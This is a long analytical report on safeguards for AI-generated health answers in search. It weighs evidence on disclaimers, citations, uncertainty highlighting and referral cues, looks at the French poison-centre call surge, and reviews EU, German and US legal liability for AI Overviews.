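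Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the disclaimer to come first, in type as large as the answer. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at MIT, argues that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". More people would surely see a warning at the top, but the evidence that seeing it would make them more careful is much weaker.

### Do disclaimers make people more careful?

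In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the answers had a disclaimer. For those seven, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7%, and it was just as high for some of the answers without a disclaimer.

| Chatbot's answer | Disclaimer? | Thought it was accurate | Would seek a second opinion |
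|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, accurate | Yes | 86.1% | 50.4% |
| Heartburn, inaccurate | Yes | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Rash, inaccurate | No | 21.7% | About 88% |
| Chest pain, inaccurate | No | 27.0% | 87.8% |
| Headache with disturbed vision, inaccurate | No | 35.7% | 73.9% |

In these examples, people's readiness to seek a second opinion seems to depend mostly on how bad the advice looked. The heartburn answer included advice to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", followed by a disclaimer that it was no substitute for a professional opinion. Most participants recognised the advice as wrong, so the disclaimer probably did little to protect them. Subtler errors are more dangerous. For example, more than a third of participants accepted that a headache with disturbed vision was probably just eye strain or dehydration.

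The study doesn't show that disclaimers are useless. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without, so people had less reason to doubt the answers that carried one. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy without having a clinician check. One published figure must also be wrong. The paper reports that only 40.9% of people would seek a second opinion on a wrong answer about a feverish child, but the maximum shares it gives for neutral and negative responses imply at least 63%.

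*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller study by a Californian high-school student, tested where to put the disclaimer. Fifty-two people read short paragraphs about medicine, finance or AI and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 for small print at the end, 3.40 for bold print at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top. These differences were not statistically significant. People who had seen no disclaimer still gave an average rating of 3.12, which suggests that the question didn't measure influence very well.

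One of Todkar's participants trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a 2021 study of voice assistants that gave medical information, reports that one participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer", while another found the advice more credible without it. Most participants said it reminded them not to follow the advice automatically. A disclaimer can apparently increase trust in a product and still make some users more cautious about a particular answer.

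Li and Aral ran the largest relevant test as part of an experiment on ways of presenting AI answers. Before reading any answers, 812 participants saw a description of AI search, adapted from Google's own, that praised its use of high-quality web results but warned that it could misinterpret sources, get facts wrong and show bias. Their trust was 0.011 points lower on a seven-point scale than that of people who hadn't read the description, which is effectively no difference. Among people without a college degree, the description significantly increased willingness to share the answers. Companies often mix caution with praise in this way, though the description was not purely a warning.

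Warnings have worked better in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Participants who were told how often the AI was wrong, in the first experiment, or given a general warning, in the second, made fewer errors than those who received no warning. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but they copied its mistakes less when they later worked alone.

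Someone reading an answer box is like the participants who could still see the AI's suggestion, so the third result is discouraging. The first result suggests that Google could try giving an error rate instead of writing that AI "may include mistakes", but it would need to measure that rate for health answers before doing so.

Repetition could also weaken a warning. In one experimental condition of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), every piece of AI advice carried the same reminder to verify the information. The researchers acknowledged that such a reminder may lose its effect over time. A person who has already seen the same line under a recipe and a football score has little reason to read it under a drug dose.

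### Citations and trust

Unlike a disclaimer, a link to a source gives the reader something specific to check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it showed the web address.

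| Citations shown | Average trust out of 10 | People who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | n/a |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and adding four more made no significant difference. The researchers' software found the citations by searching Google for pages related to each finished answer, so the answers were not based on them. This is one of the ways Agnoli's team suspect Google may choose links for overviews.

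The software gave some participants random citations taken from other people's questions. The abstract states that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the paper's regression makes this doubtful. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by only 0.13, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Relevant and random citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, which participants did for fewer than 10% of the answers. Trust in those answers wasn't low enough to explain the whole gap in trust between the relevant-citation and random-citation groups. Some of the gap probably came from chance differences between the people in each group, which the analysis underestimated by counting each person ten times. The published statistics therefore overstate the certainty of the 0.4-point gain from having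 citations.

Li and Aral ran a larger experiment and found a smaller effect. Adding clickable references to Google's AI answers raised trust by 0.091 points on their seven-point scale. Unlike the trust gap between AI answers and snippets, this gain passed their random reassignment check (p = 0.03). The gain was less than a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation, which was roughly 1.2 points.

In some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not significant. Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, so they hadn't ignored the references entirely. But they showed no sign of noticing a bad link even in the first answer, when they were paying the most attention.

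The evidence that references raise trust is weaker for health. They did not significantly raise trust in the answers about vaccine schedules or universal healthcare, the two topics closest to medicine. Results for single topics are less precise than the overall average, so a small effect is still possible.

### Does a citation help someone who doesn't open it?

In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a cited source on only about 1% of pages with an overview. Readers who don't click can use a citation only as a sign of quality, which works only if answers with citations are better than answers without, and in Agnoli's audit they were not. Unopened citations may therefore slightly raise trust in both good and bad answers.

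Citations were more useful to people who checked them. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues gave an average trust rating of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they had checked, about the same as answers with no citations. Checking seems to have removed any extra trust the citations had created. However, the people who checked may have been more doubtful from the start, and the study found that checking was associated with lower trust in general.

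Participants checked citations on fewer than one in ten answers, but 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment. Many people check citations occasionally, which is consistent with the gap between Annenberg's survey and Pew's records.

Health answers are also harder to check than the answers in Ding's experiment. A web address about gardening is obviously wrong under an answer about the moon, but the pages linked to the advice about keeping a child awake were at least on the right subject, which made the mismatch much harder to spot.

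Citations can still protect people who never open them, because somebody else might. Google removed the Utah seizure snippet because someone did. Auditors also need the links to measure how well sources support the answers. Google therefore has good reason to keep them, but checks by others do little to protect the first people who see a wrong answer.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A search engine could mark the least certain statements in an answer instead of warning about the whole answer. Li and Aral showed 817 people answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers assigned the colours by checking the claims themselves.

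Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, more than references raised it. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours, so most of the drop probably came from the orange-only version. The effect was significant for both the vaccine and healthcare questions.

However, participants who saw highlighting clicked less and spent about five seconds less on each page, so they became more doubtful without investigating further. This doubt would protect them from a wrong answer but could also lead them to dismiss a right one. The researchers asked only about trust in the answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether participants doubted just the orange sentences or the rest of the answer too.

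A real system would also mark some sentences incorrectly. HallOumi, the grounding checker in Agnoli's audit, classified about a quarter of supported statements as unsupported. If Google relied on a similar checker, readers would see orange on many sentences that had good sources. Green could also mislead readers, because it would mean only that other pages agree, and on some health questions most of the top pages are wrong.

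### Referrals and the French poison centres

A referral cue requires more of the reader than a citation or a coloured sentence does, and the French poison centres may show what happens when many people follow one. According to the Agence France-Presse report of 26 November 2026, carried by Noovo Info, calls rose at each of five centres. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) draws on the same report and on France Télévisions reporting, but some of the figures differ.

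| Centre | Rise reported by AFP | Rise reported by Korvaul | Rise after 23 July implied by AFP's July–August figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Up to more than 100% since 23 July | More than 100% | n/a |
| Marseille | 78% in July and August, 140% recently | 78%, with daily peaks above 140% | About 120% |
| Bordeaux | 51% in July and August | 42% to 51% | About 80% |
| Lyon | 33% in July and August | 33% | About 50% |
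| Toulouse | 22% in July and August | From about 100 calls a day to between 250 and 300 | About 35% |

The last column is a rough calculation. Overviews were available in France for only 40 of the 62 days in July and August, so if calls were normal until the launch, the rise afterwards must have been about one and a half times the two-month average. Marseille's adjusted figure is then close to its more recent 140%. Toulouse is still puzzling, because a 35% rise is much smaller than a doubling or tripling. Calls there may have kept growing in the autumn, or the two reports may have counted different things.

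Callers asked about old yoghurt, a slug in a salad and a pancake left out of the fridge, but the Paris centre was also handling paracetamol overdoses and a child who had swallowed soap. The published figures don't separate needless calls from real poisonings, so some of the extra calls may have been valuable. Yophy (2026) cautions in *Google et ChatGPT* that the centres' complaints should not deter anyone who really suspects poisoning.

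### How much of the rise comes from overviews?

In Paris, at least half of callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. Plenty of callers presumably searched Google before July too, and without knowing how many mentioned it then, the centres can't work out how many calls the AI answers caused. For example, if a centre's calls rose from 100 to 200 a day and half of the callers now mention one of these tools, those 100 people could account for the entire increase, but some of them would have called anyway.

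The figure also combines overviews with chatbots. Overviews are the more likely cause because of the timing, but chatbots could also have contributed if more people started using them over the summer or if an update made them more cautious.

The increase could also be seasonal, since summer holidays, food left in the heat and autumn mushrooms could all lead to more calls. Comparing the calls with those from the same months of 2025 would largely remove this problem, but AFP doesn't specify whether the centres did that or used the spring instead. An ordinary summer is unlikely to double a centre's calls, though it might explain a good part of Lyon's 33% increase.

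The centres supplied these figures while asking the health ministry for money, so independent researchers should check them against the call records. They could also check poison centre calls in other countries, most of which got Google's overviews before France and on different dates. If calls jumped soon after each launch, neither the season nor a single chatbot update could easily explain the pattern. Until someone does this, the most reasonable reading is that overviews caused a substantial share of the French increase, but nobody knows how large.

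Korvaul argues that companies' models automatically send people to emergency lines because the companies fear legal liability. This is plausible for questions about poisoning, but Hu's audit shows that overviews don't refer everyone.

Besides more money, staff are considering a recorded greeting asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. They also want to publish more advice on their websites and persuade AI companies to stop recommending the centres by default. Belgian poison centres have already changed their website, but it is too early to know whether that has helped. The French health ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. By the time of the report, Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had not replied to letters asking them to improve their answers.

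### A hypothetical with 10,000 worried searchers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 worried people search for advice about something they or their children have swallowed, and 100 of them need help. Google could show everyone a cue to call a poison centre, or it could use a selective cue that reaches 95 of the 100 but also alarms 5% of the other 9,900. For simplicity, assume that everyone who sees a cue calls and nobody else does.

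| | No cue | Cue for everyone | Selective cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 0 | 10,000 | 590 |
| People who need help and call | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Needless calls | 0 | 9,900 | 495 |

Even with the selective cue, about five in six calls are needless, because far more people don't need help than do. Showing the cue to everyone helps the last five people who need it but adds 9,405 needless calls, or 1,881 for each of them. Some people would accept that many needless calls if one of those five would otherwise die.

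However, needless calls also delay urgent ones, so even a cue shown to everyone who needs it could leave a caller with a poisoned child on hold. At Marseille's evening rate of about 40 calls an hour, the calls from the selective cue would take about 15 hours to get through, and those from the universal cue about 250 hours.

People also don't follow every cue. If half of those who saw the selective cue called, about 48 of the 100 people who needed help would get it, and there would be about 248 needless calls. If people had become so used to the universal cue that only one in ten called, it would do worse on both counts, with only 10 of the 100 getting help and 990 needless calls. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured how quickly people start to ignore referral cues in answer boxes.

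The best choice also depends on how many of the people asking a question need help. If only 10 of the 10,000 searchers needed help, as might be true for slightly old yoghurt, the same selective cue would produce more than 50 needless calls for each useful one. If 1,000 needed help, as might be true for a swallowed button battery, about two-thirds of the calls would be useful, and showing a cue to everyone would be much easier to justify.

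No audit has measured both of the rates this calculation needs. Agnoli's 94.9% is the share of overviews that met the physicians' criteria for urgency, so it can't be used for the 95 in 100 here, which is the share of sick people who received a cue. To estimate the rate of false alarms, auditors would have to send Google a large set of harmless questions, such as the one about the slug, and count how many answers told the reader to call someone.

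### Which signals change what people do

Of these signals, only referral cues have evidence, though imperfect, that large numbers of people act on them outside an experiment. They push people towards professional help, which adds work for whoever answers the phone. Uncertainty marks make people more doubtful, even of some good answers, but don't make them check more. Citations make people trust an answer slightly more, whether or not it deserves it, and mainly help the few who open them. General disclaimers have no reliable effect in either direction. They cost Google almost nothing, so it might as well move them to the top, but it shouldn't count them as protection.

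Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost in Agnoli's audit were for omissions. Google can't highlight a missing sentence or attach a link to it, and a general disclaimer doesn't identify what is missing. A specific referral cue can supply the missing information. "Call an ambulance if the seizure lasts more than five minutes" is a referral and also one of the facts the Utah snippet lacked. It should produce fewer needless calls than "consult a professional", because a bystander can time the seizure. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings tied to particular symptoms for similar reasons, although their study didn't test them against general ones.

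## When to withhold the answer, restrict its sources or require oversight

Warnings, links and referral cues all leave the answer on the page. Google can also act earlier, by showing no answer box or by controlling what goes into it, and regulators and courts can push the company to do so.

### What Google's policies cover

In its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), prepared for the European Commission, Google acknowledges that people may find content in features such as snippets more credible because of how Google presents it. Google therefore applies broader content rules to these features than to ordinary results, where it removes pages only in limited cases such as spam and valid legal complaints.

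Google's rules for snippets cover medical content. Google removes individual snippets that break the rules, and it stops showing snippets from any website with many violations. This penalty suits a site that sells quack cures, but it would not have prevented the seizure snippet, which came from a good page. If the software kept distorting one hospital's pages, the penalty would remove a good source without fixing the software.

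AI Overviews follow some of the same rules, including the one against contradicting expert consensus. Before Gemini writes anything, Google also runs the query through classifiers, programs that sort queries into categories. Google's examples are queries that may be seeking hate speech, violent or sexually explicit content, or content about people who aren't public figures.

All of these examples involve people looking for something that Google doesn't want to supply. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler has a legitimate question, but the answer could be dangerous. Google may have other classifiers for medical risk, but they can't be blocking much, because Agnoli and colleagues got overviews for nearly all their questions, including the high-risk ones.

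heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from a German technology news site, reports that Google has cut the rate of overviews on sensitive topics such as medicine to sometimes less than 1%. The closest match in the audits is Aral's finding that 1% of Covid queries got an AI answer in 2024, but that figure was 66% a year later. If Google did hold back on health, it seems to have largely stopped.

### Blocking a phrase or a class of questions

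After The Guardian's investigation, Google removed overviews for particular search phrases about liver tests, but close variants still produced them for a time. To block overviews for all requests to interpret a test result, Google would need software that recognises such requests in any wording. That software would miss some of these requests and remove answers to some harmless questions.

Agnoli's team urge Google to disable overviews on questions that are too complex or risky, or to have the overview decline to advise and refer the reader to a doctor. Judging by their data, choosing those questions would be hard, although the team call this an easy step. The table shows the results of applying four possible rules to their 3,611 questions, counting a question as complex if physicians had written at least eight criteria for it.

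| Withhold the overview if the question is | Questions affected | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 720 (20%) | Removes answers on emergencies, the theme with the best scores |
| Complex | 2,834 (78%) | Keeps questions with four to seven criteria, which scored worst |
| Complex or high-risk | 3,001 (83%) | Removes most answers, good and bad |
| Both complex and high-risk | 553 (15%) | Keeps most of the poor answers |

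The percentages would be lower for ordinary searches, which are shorter and simpler. But Google can't count physicians' criteria for a query no physician has seen, so it would have to guess the complexity from the wording. Risk alone is also a poor guide, since overviews scored better on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones.

### When is no box better than a box?

The answer depends on how often the box is wrong. Bink's snippet experiment gives a rough way to estimate the break-even point. With no snippet, 65.6% of participants ended with the correct answer, compared with 75.0% after a right snippet and 32.3% after a wrong one. If a share *w* of boxes is wrong, showing them makes no overall difference when:

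75.0 × (1 − *w*) + 32.3 × *w* = 65.6

This gives *w* ≈ 0.22. On average, readers do better with the boxes than without them only if fewer than about 22% of the boxes are wrong. Calculating from how much people changed their answers, instead of from their final answers, raises the threshold to about a third. Both figures rest on one small experiment.

The calculation also treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. Someone who wrongly believes that melatonin doesn't help with jet lag loses some sleep, while a wrong dose of warfarin can kill. When a wrong answer could be fatal, the acceptable error rate is far below 22%.

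In Agnoli's audit, 13.0% of overviews on emergency questions contained a claim physicians had warned against, compared with 35.4% on questions that needed enough detail for a decision. These rates are only loosely comparable with the threshold, because one bad claim doesn't make a whole overview wrong. Still, the gap between the two rates is a good reason to withhold overviews for certain types of question rather than for all health questions.

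Withholding the answer also has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Ordinary results vary in quality, and the students in Pogacar's study did worse with mostly incorrect results than with no results. Google keeps legal but potentially harmful pages available to people who look for them, and it rates some of the resulting risks to public health as elevated even after its precautions. Without an overview that would have corrected them, someone who searches for a miracle cure may therefore find only pages that support their belief.

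Google would also have to withhold the featured snippet, which often appears when there is no overview. Some people would ask a chatbot instead. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the European Union.

### Panels written by health bodies

Google could show text that a health body has written for the purpose. It tried this in Germany in November 2020, in partnership with the federal health ministry. *Unzulässigkeit von auf Google vorbehaltenen Infoboxen des Bundesgesundheitsministeriums* (2021), a judgment by Munich's regional court (LG München I), describes the arrangement. Anyone who searched for one of about 160 conditions saw a panel with tabs for an overview, symptoms and treatments. The ministry wrote the text specially for search engines, and the panel linked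 to the full article on the ministry's portal. On a phone, the panel appeared between the advertisements and the ordinary results.

A panel like this avoids several of the failures in earlier cases. No software cuts or rewrites the text. The writers know that it will appear alone, so they can put the warning in the same sentence as the advice. Doctors can review it once, everyone sees the same version, and a correction reaches all readers.

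Its main weakness is coverage, because about 160 panels on named conditions can't answer most of what people ask. A parent whose child has bumped their head, for example, has no diagnosis to look up. The ministry also deliberately left controversies, such as those over vaccination and mammography, out of its portal, although people may badly need reliable answers about them.

NetDoktor, a commercial health site, challenged the German panels in court because Google had reserved them for the ministry. In February 2021 the court granted an interim injunction, holding that the exclusive arrangement restricted competition. NetDoktor's overall traffic had barely changed. In the panels' first month it received 17.7 million clicks from Google Search, about 60 times as many as the ministry's portal, although its click rate on a selection of important search terms had fallen by about a third.

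The injunction covers panels reserved for the ministry by prior arrangement, not health panels in general. Google might therefore comply with it by accepting text from any publisher that meets a medical standard, but someone would have to set that standard and check the text.

### Would better sources make better overviews?

A less drastic option is to keep the overview but restrict the sources Gemini reads. Agnoli's team suggest it should favor academic and government sites over commercial ones. Grossman and colleagues advise companies to use more popular and reputable sources, and note that the Russian search engine Yandex appears to build its summaries from its top five ordinary results. Menczer and three co-authors want health answers to draw only on sources that professional medical bodies have vetted.

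Agnoli's results are discouraging for all of these proposals. Neither the quality of an overview's sources nor their support for its statements predicted its score on the physicians' criteria well. Even the stronger of the two correlations with source quality was only 0.10, so source quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in overviews' rankings.

However, the audit compared overviews as Google normally produces them, so it didn't test the effect of restricting sources. Fernández-Pichel's experiment is closer to such a test, and its models hardly ever failed when all the passages they received were correct. Good sources therefore probably help if the model bases its answer on them.

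Nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini bases its answers on the pages it links to. If it writes mostly from its training and finds links afterwards, restricting it to an approved list of sources would change the links but not the answer. Readers might then trust the same wrong answer more because a hospital's name appears beside it. A direct test would compare answers that Gemini writes from approved pages with answers it writes from the open web.

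An approved list also has practical problems. Grossman's team found that websites blocking Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI, are less likely to be cited in AI answers than in ordinary results. If a hospital blocks the crawler, adding it to the list may achieve little. The list would also have to differ by country, or a reader in Britain could get an American emergency number from a reliable American source.

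### Matching the safeguard to the question

No single safeguard suits every health question. The table proposes one for each of six common types.

| Type of question | Safeguard | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency first aid | Fixed panel from a first-aid body, with the local emergency number first | The steps are short and mostly the same for everyone, and there is no time to check them | Evidence that snippets drop the instruction to call for help; judgement that a panel would do better |
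| Interpreting a test result | No overview or snippet; a link to an official page on why ranges differ | The answer depends on the patient and the laboratory | Mostly judgement, supported by experts' criticism of the liver test answers |
| Medicine doses | The complete dosing section of the country's official leaflet, with advice to ask a pharmacist | One wrong number can injure someone, and age, weight or other medicines can change it | Some evidence that snippets are incomplete; judgement on the remedy |
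| Whether a treatment works | An overview based on a systematic review or guideline; no box if there is none | The answer is much the same for many readers, and a wrong one changes decisions | Evidence from experiments on people and on language models |
| Mental health crisis | A helpline panel with no generated advice | The reader needs a person, and a badly worded answer could put them off | Mostly judgement |
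| Simple facts | Keep the overview or snippet | Errors usually do little harm, and withholding would remove many useful answers | Mostly judgement |

The entry on treatments has the best support, because Bink's and Pogacar's experiments measured decisions on this kind of question. But nobody has tested whether limiting an overview to systematic reviews leads to better decisions. Many treatments have no good review, and readers asking about those would see only the ordinary search results.

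The case for withholding overviews is less clear in emergencies. In Agnoli's audit, overviews conveyed the right urgency in about 95% of the cases checked, so replacing them with links alone could make results worse. A panel helps only if Google recognises the emergency and has a panel for it. Until it does, an overview that tells people to call an ambulance is better than nothing.

Google already uses a similar safeguard for mental health searches. It says it has become better at detecting searches about suicide, self-harm, substance abuse and eating disorders, and at showing the number of a national helpline. It gives no figures on how many people called or whether the calls helped.

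Some queries fit more than one row. A search about how much paracetamol is dangerous could come from a parent checking a bottle or from someone thinking of suicide. Showing a poison centre's number and a suicide helpline would cover both, though the helpline would alarm some parents. When a query could belong to two types, the more cautious safeguard is usually better, provided Google tracks how many needless calls it causes.

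### Harm that leaves no record

Adjusting these rules requires knowing when an answer has harmed someone. Menczer and co-authors open with the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. They never recovered the conversation, so they could not check what it had told him.

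This is a documented injury involving a chatbot, though nobody can be sure what advice the man received without seeing the conversation. Advice from an answer box would probably have been harder to trace, because a chatbot usually keeps a history that its user can reopen, while an AI Overview may change between searches.

Menczer's team contrast this with medicine, where a doctor's advice goes into a patient's chart and a drug injury can lead to a public report. They propose similar records for AI:

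- People should have a right to see their own health exchanges with an AI system, so they can show them to a doctor.
- Companies should report harmful exchanges, including those they flag internally, to a system that collects and investigates them.
- Independent researchers should have continuing access to the systems that the public uses, in every language they serve.

The first proposal would be the most useful for answer boxes. If Google saved the text of each health overview with the user's search history, a doctor could read what the patient had read. But many people search without an account, and others won't want a company to keep more data about their illnesses. Menczer's team acknowledge that these measures would expose more sensitive information and say the rules must specify who can see what.

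Reports of harm could reveal a pattern, such as several people taking the same wrong dose. But like news reports, they wouldn't give an error rate, and they would miss most cases of false reassurance. Menczer's team add that companies have little reason to report cases against their own interest, so the team want researchers to have direct access. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, but the team say companies have fallen well short of complying.

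### What European law requires of Google

That requirement is part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Google Search has more than 364 million monthly users there.

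Under Article 34, Google must assess the systemic risks from the design and use of its search engine, including risks to public health. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission shares enforcement with national regulators. A single wrong answer about a liver test doesn't break these rules, but Google could break them by failing to deal with a pattern of such answers.

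In practice, Google is the first to assess its own risks. For the 2025 report, it considered 39 possible harms from Search, estimating how serious each would be without its precautions and how much risk remained with them. Google says that overviews are "tightly grounded" in high-quality pages and that this makes invented statements "very rare", but it gives no figure. Agnoli later estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements, which is hard to reconcile with tight grounding.

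Google also gave the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching overviews in Europe. In August 2025 the Commission told the European Parliament that it was still reviewing the assessment, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025).

The DSA's rules for very large search engines may not cover chatbots. In October 2025 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials were assessing whether ChatGPT counts as one. It is legally unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog argues that it is, because the DSA's duties depend on the risk a service creates. If the Commission disagreed, strict rules for overviews could push people towards chatbots, which would have fewer obligations.

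### Two German rulings

On 10 September 2025, Frankfurt's regional court issued the first notable ruling on medical content in an AI Overview. A group of plastic surgeons had asked for an emergency order against an overview on penis enlargement. The overview stated that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outside the body, when they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The surgeons argued under competition law that this claim would frighten patients away.

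A German court dismissed the surgeons' lawsuit over an AI Overview. According to *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, from the marketing trade outlet PPC Land, the judges found the disputed statement "ultimately not false" in context because bullet points further down described the operation correctly. But they thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, and that health information must meet especially strict standards of accuracy and clarity. heise reports that the court left open whether an overview counts as Google's own statement.

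Judging the overview as a whole is fair to Google, but it optimistically assumes that people read to the end. Those who stop early will miss a correction in a later bullet point.

Munich's regional court answered the question that Frankfurt had left open, holding that an AI Overview is Google's own content. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, two related publishing companies complained about overviews that associated them with subscription scams. The court held that Google is directly liable for false statements in an overview and can't use the DSA's exemptions for companies that only host or find other people's material. It banned most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is interim, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

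Two of the court's reasons apply equally to health. The first is that the claim began with the overview itself, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms in the overview, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The advice to keep a child awake after a bumped head had no support in its links either. The second reason is very close to the idea of perceived authority. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the court found that the overview was complete in itself and gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it.

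Chambers' *Defamatory AI summaries* reports that the court thought it reasonable to expect Google to check automatically whether the linked pages support an overview before showing it. Blocking every overview that contains an unsupported statement would remove a great many health answers. Cited overviews in Agnoli's audit had about four checkable statements each. If each statement independently had a 56.7% chance of being supported, all four would pass in only about 10% of overviews (0.567⁴ ≈ 0.10). The real share is probably higher, because unsupported statements are likely to cluster in the same overviews. Google could instead delete only the unsupported statements, but that would shorten answers that already leave out too much.

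Neither ruling gives an injured patient an easy route to compensation. Businesses brought both cases to protect their trade or reputation, and they had screenshots. A patient would first have to prove what the overview said, and most couldn't unless someone had kept a record. Omissions would be even harder to remedy, because a court can more easily order Google to stop repeating a false claim than specify every warning an answer should contain.

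### The unsettled position in the United States

American law is less clear. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Menczer and co-authors consider it unsettled whether this protection covers AI summaries and chatbot answers, partly because the user's prompt shapes the result. The Munich court's reasoning would suggest Section 230 doesn't cover them, since the company's system writes the sentences, but American courts don't have to follow that reasoning.

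Menczer's team want legislators to remove Section 230 protection for harmful AI-generated health content and extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Malpractice law fits answer boxes poorly because it is based on the care a doctor owes a particular patient, whereas an overview is generated from a few typed words without any examination of the person who typed them. A duty to test health answers and correct known errors would suit a search engine better.

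Liability could also lead to needless referrals. A company that fears lawsuits over false reassurance, but faces no penalty for false alarms, has an incentive to tell more people to call a doctor or a poison centre. Korvaul blames this fear for the large number of calls in France. Any new liability rule should therefore account for missed emergencies and also for needless referrals, which add to the work of the staff who answer the phones.
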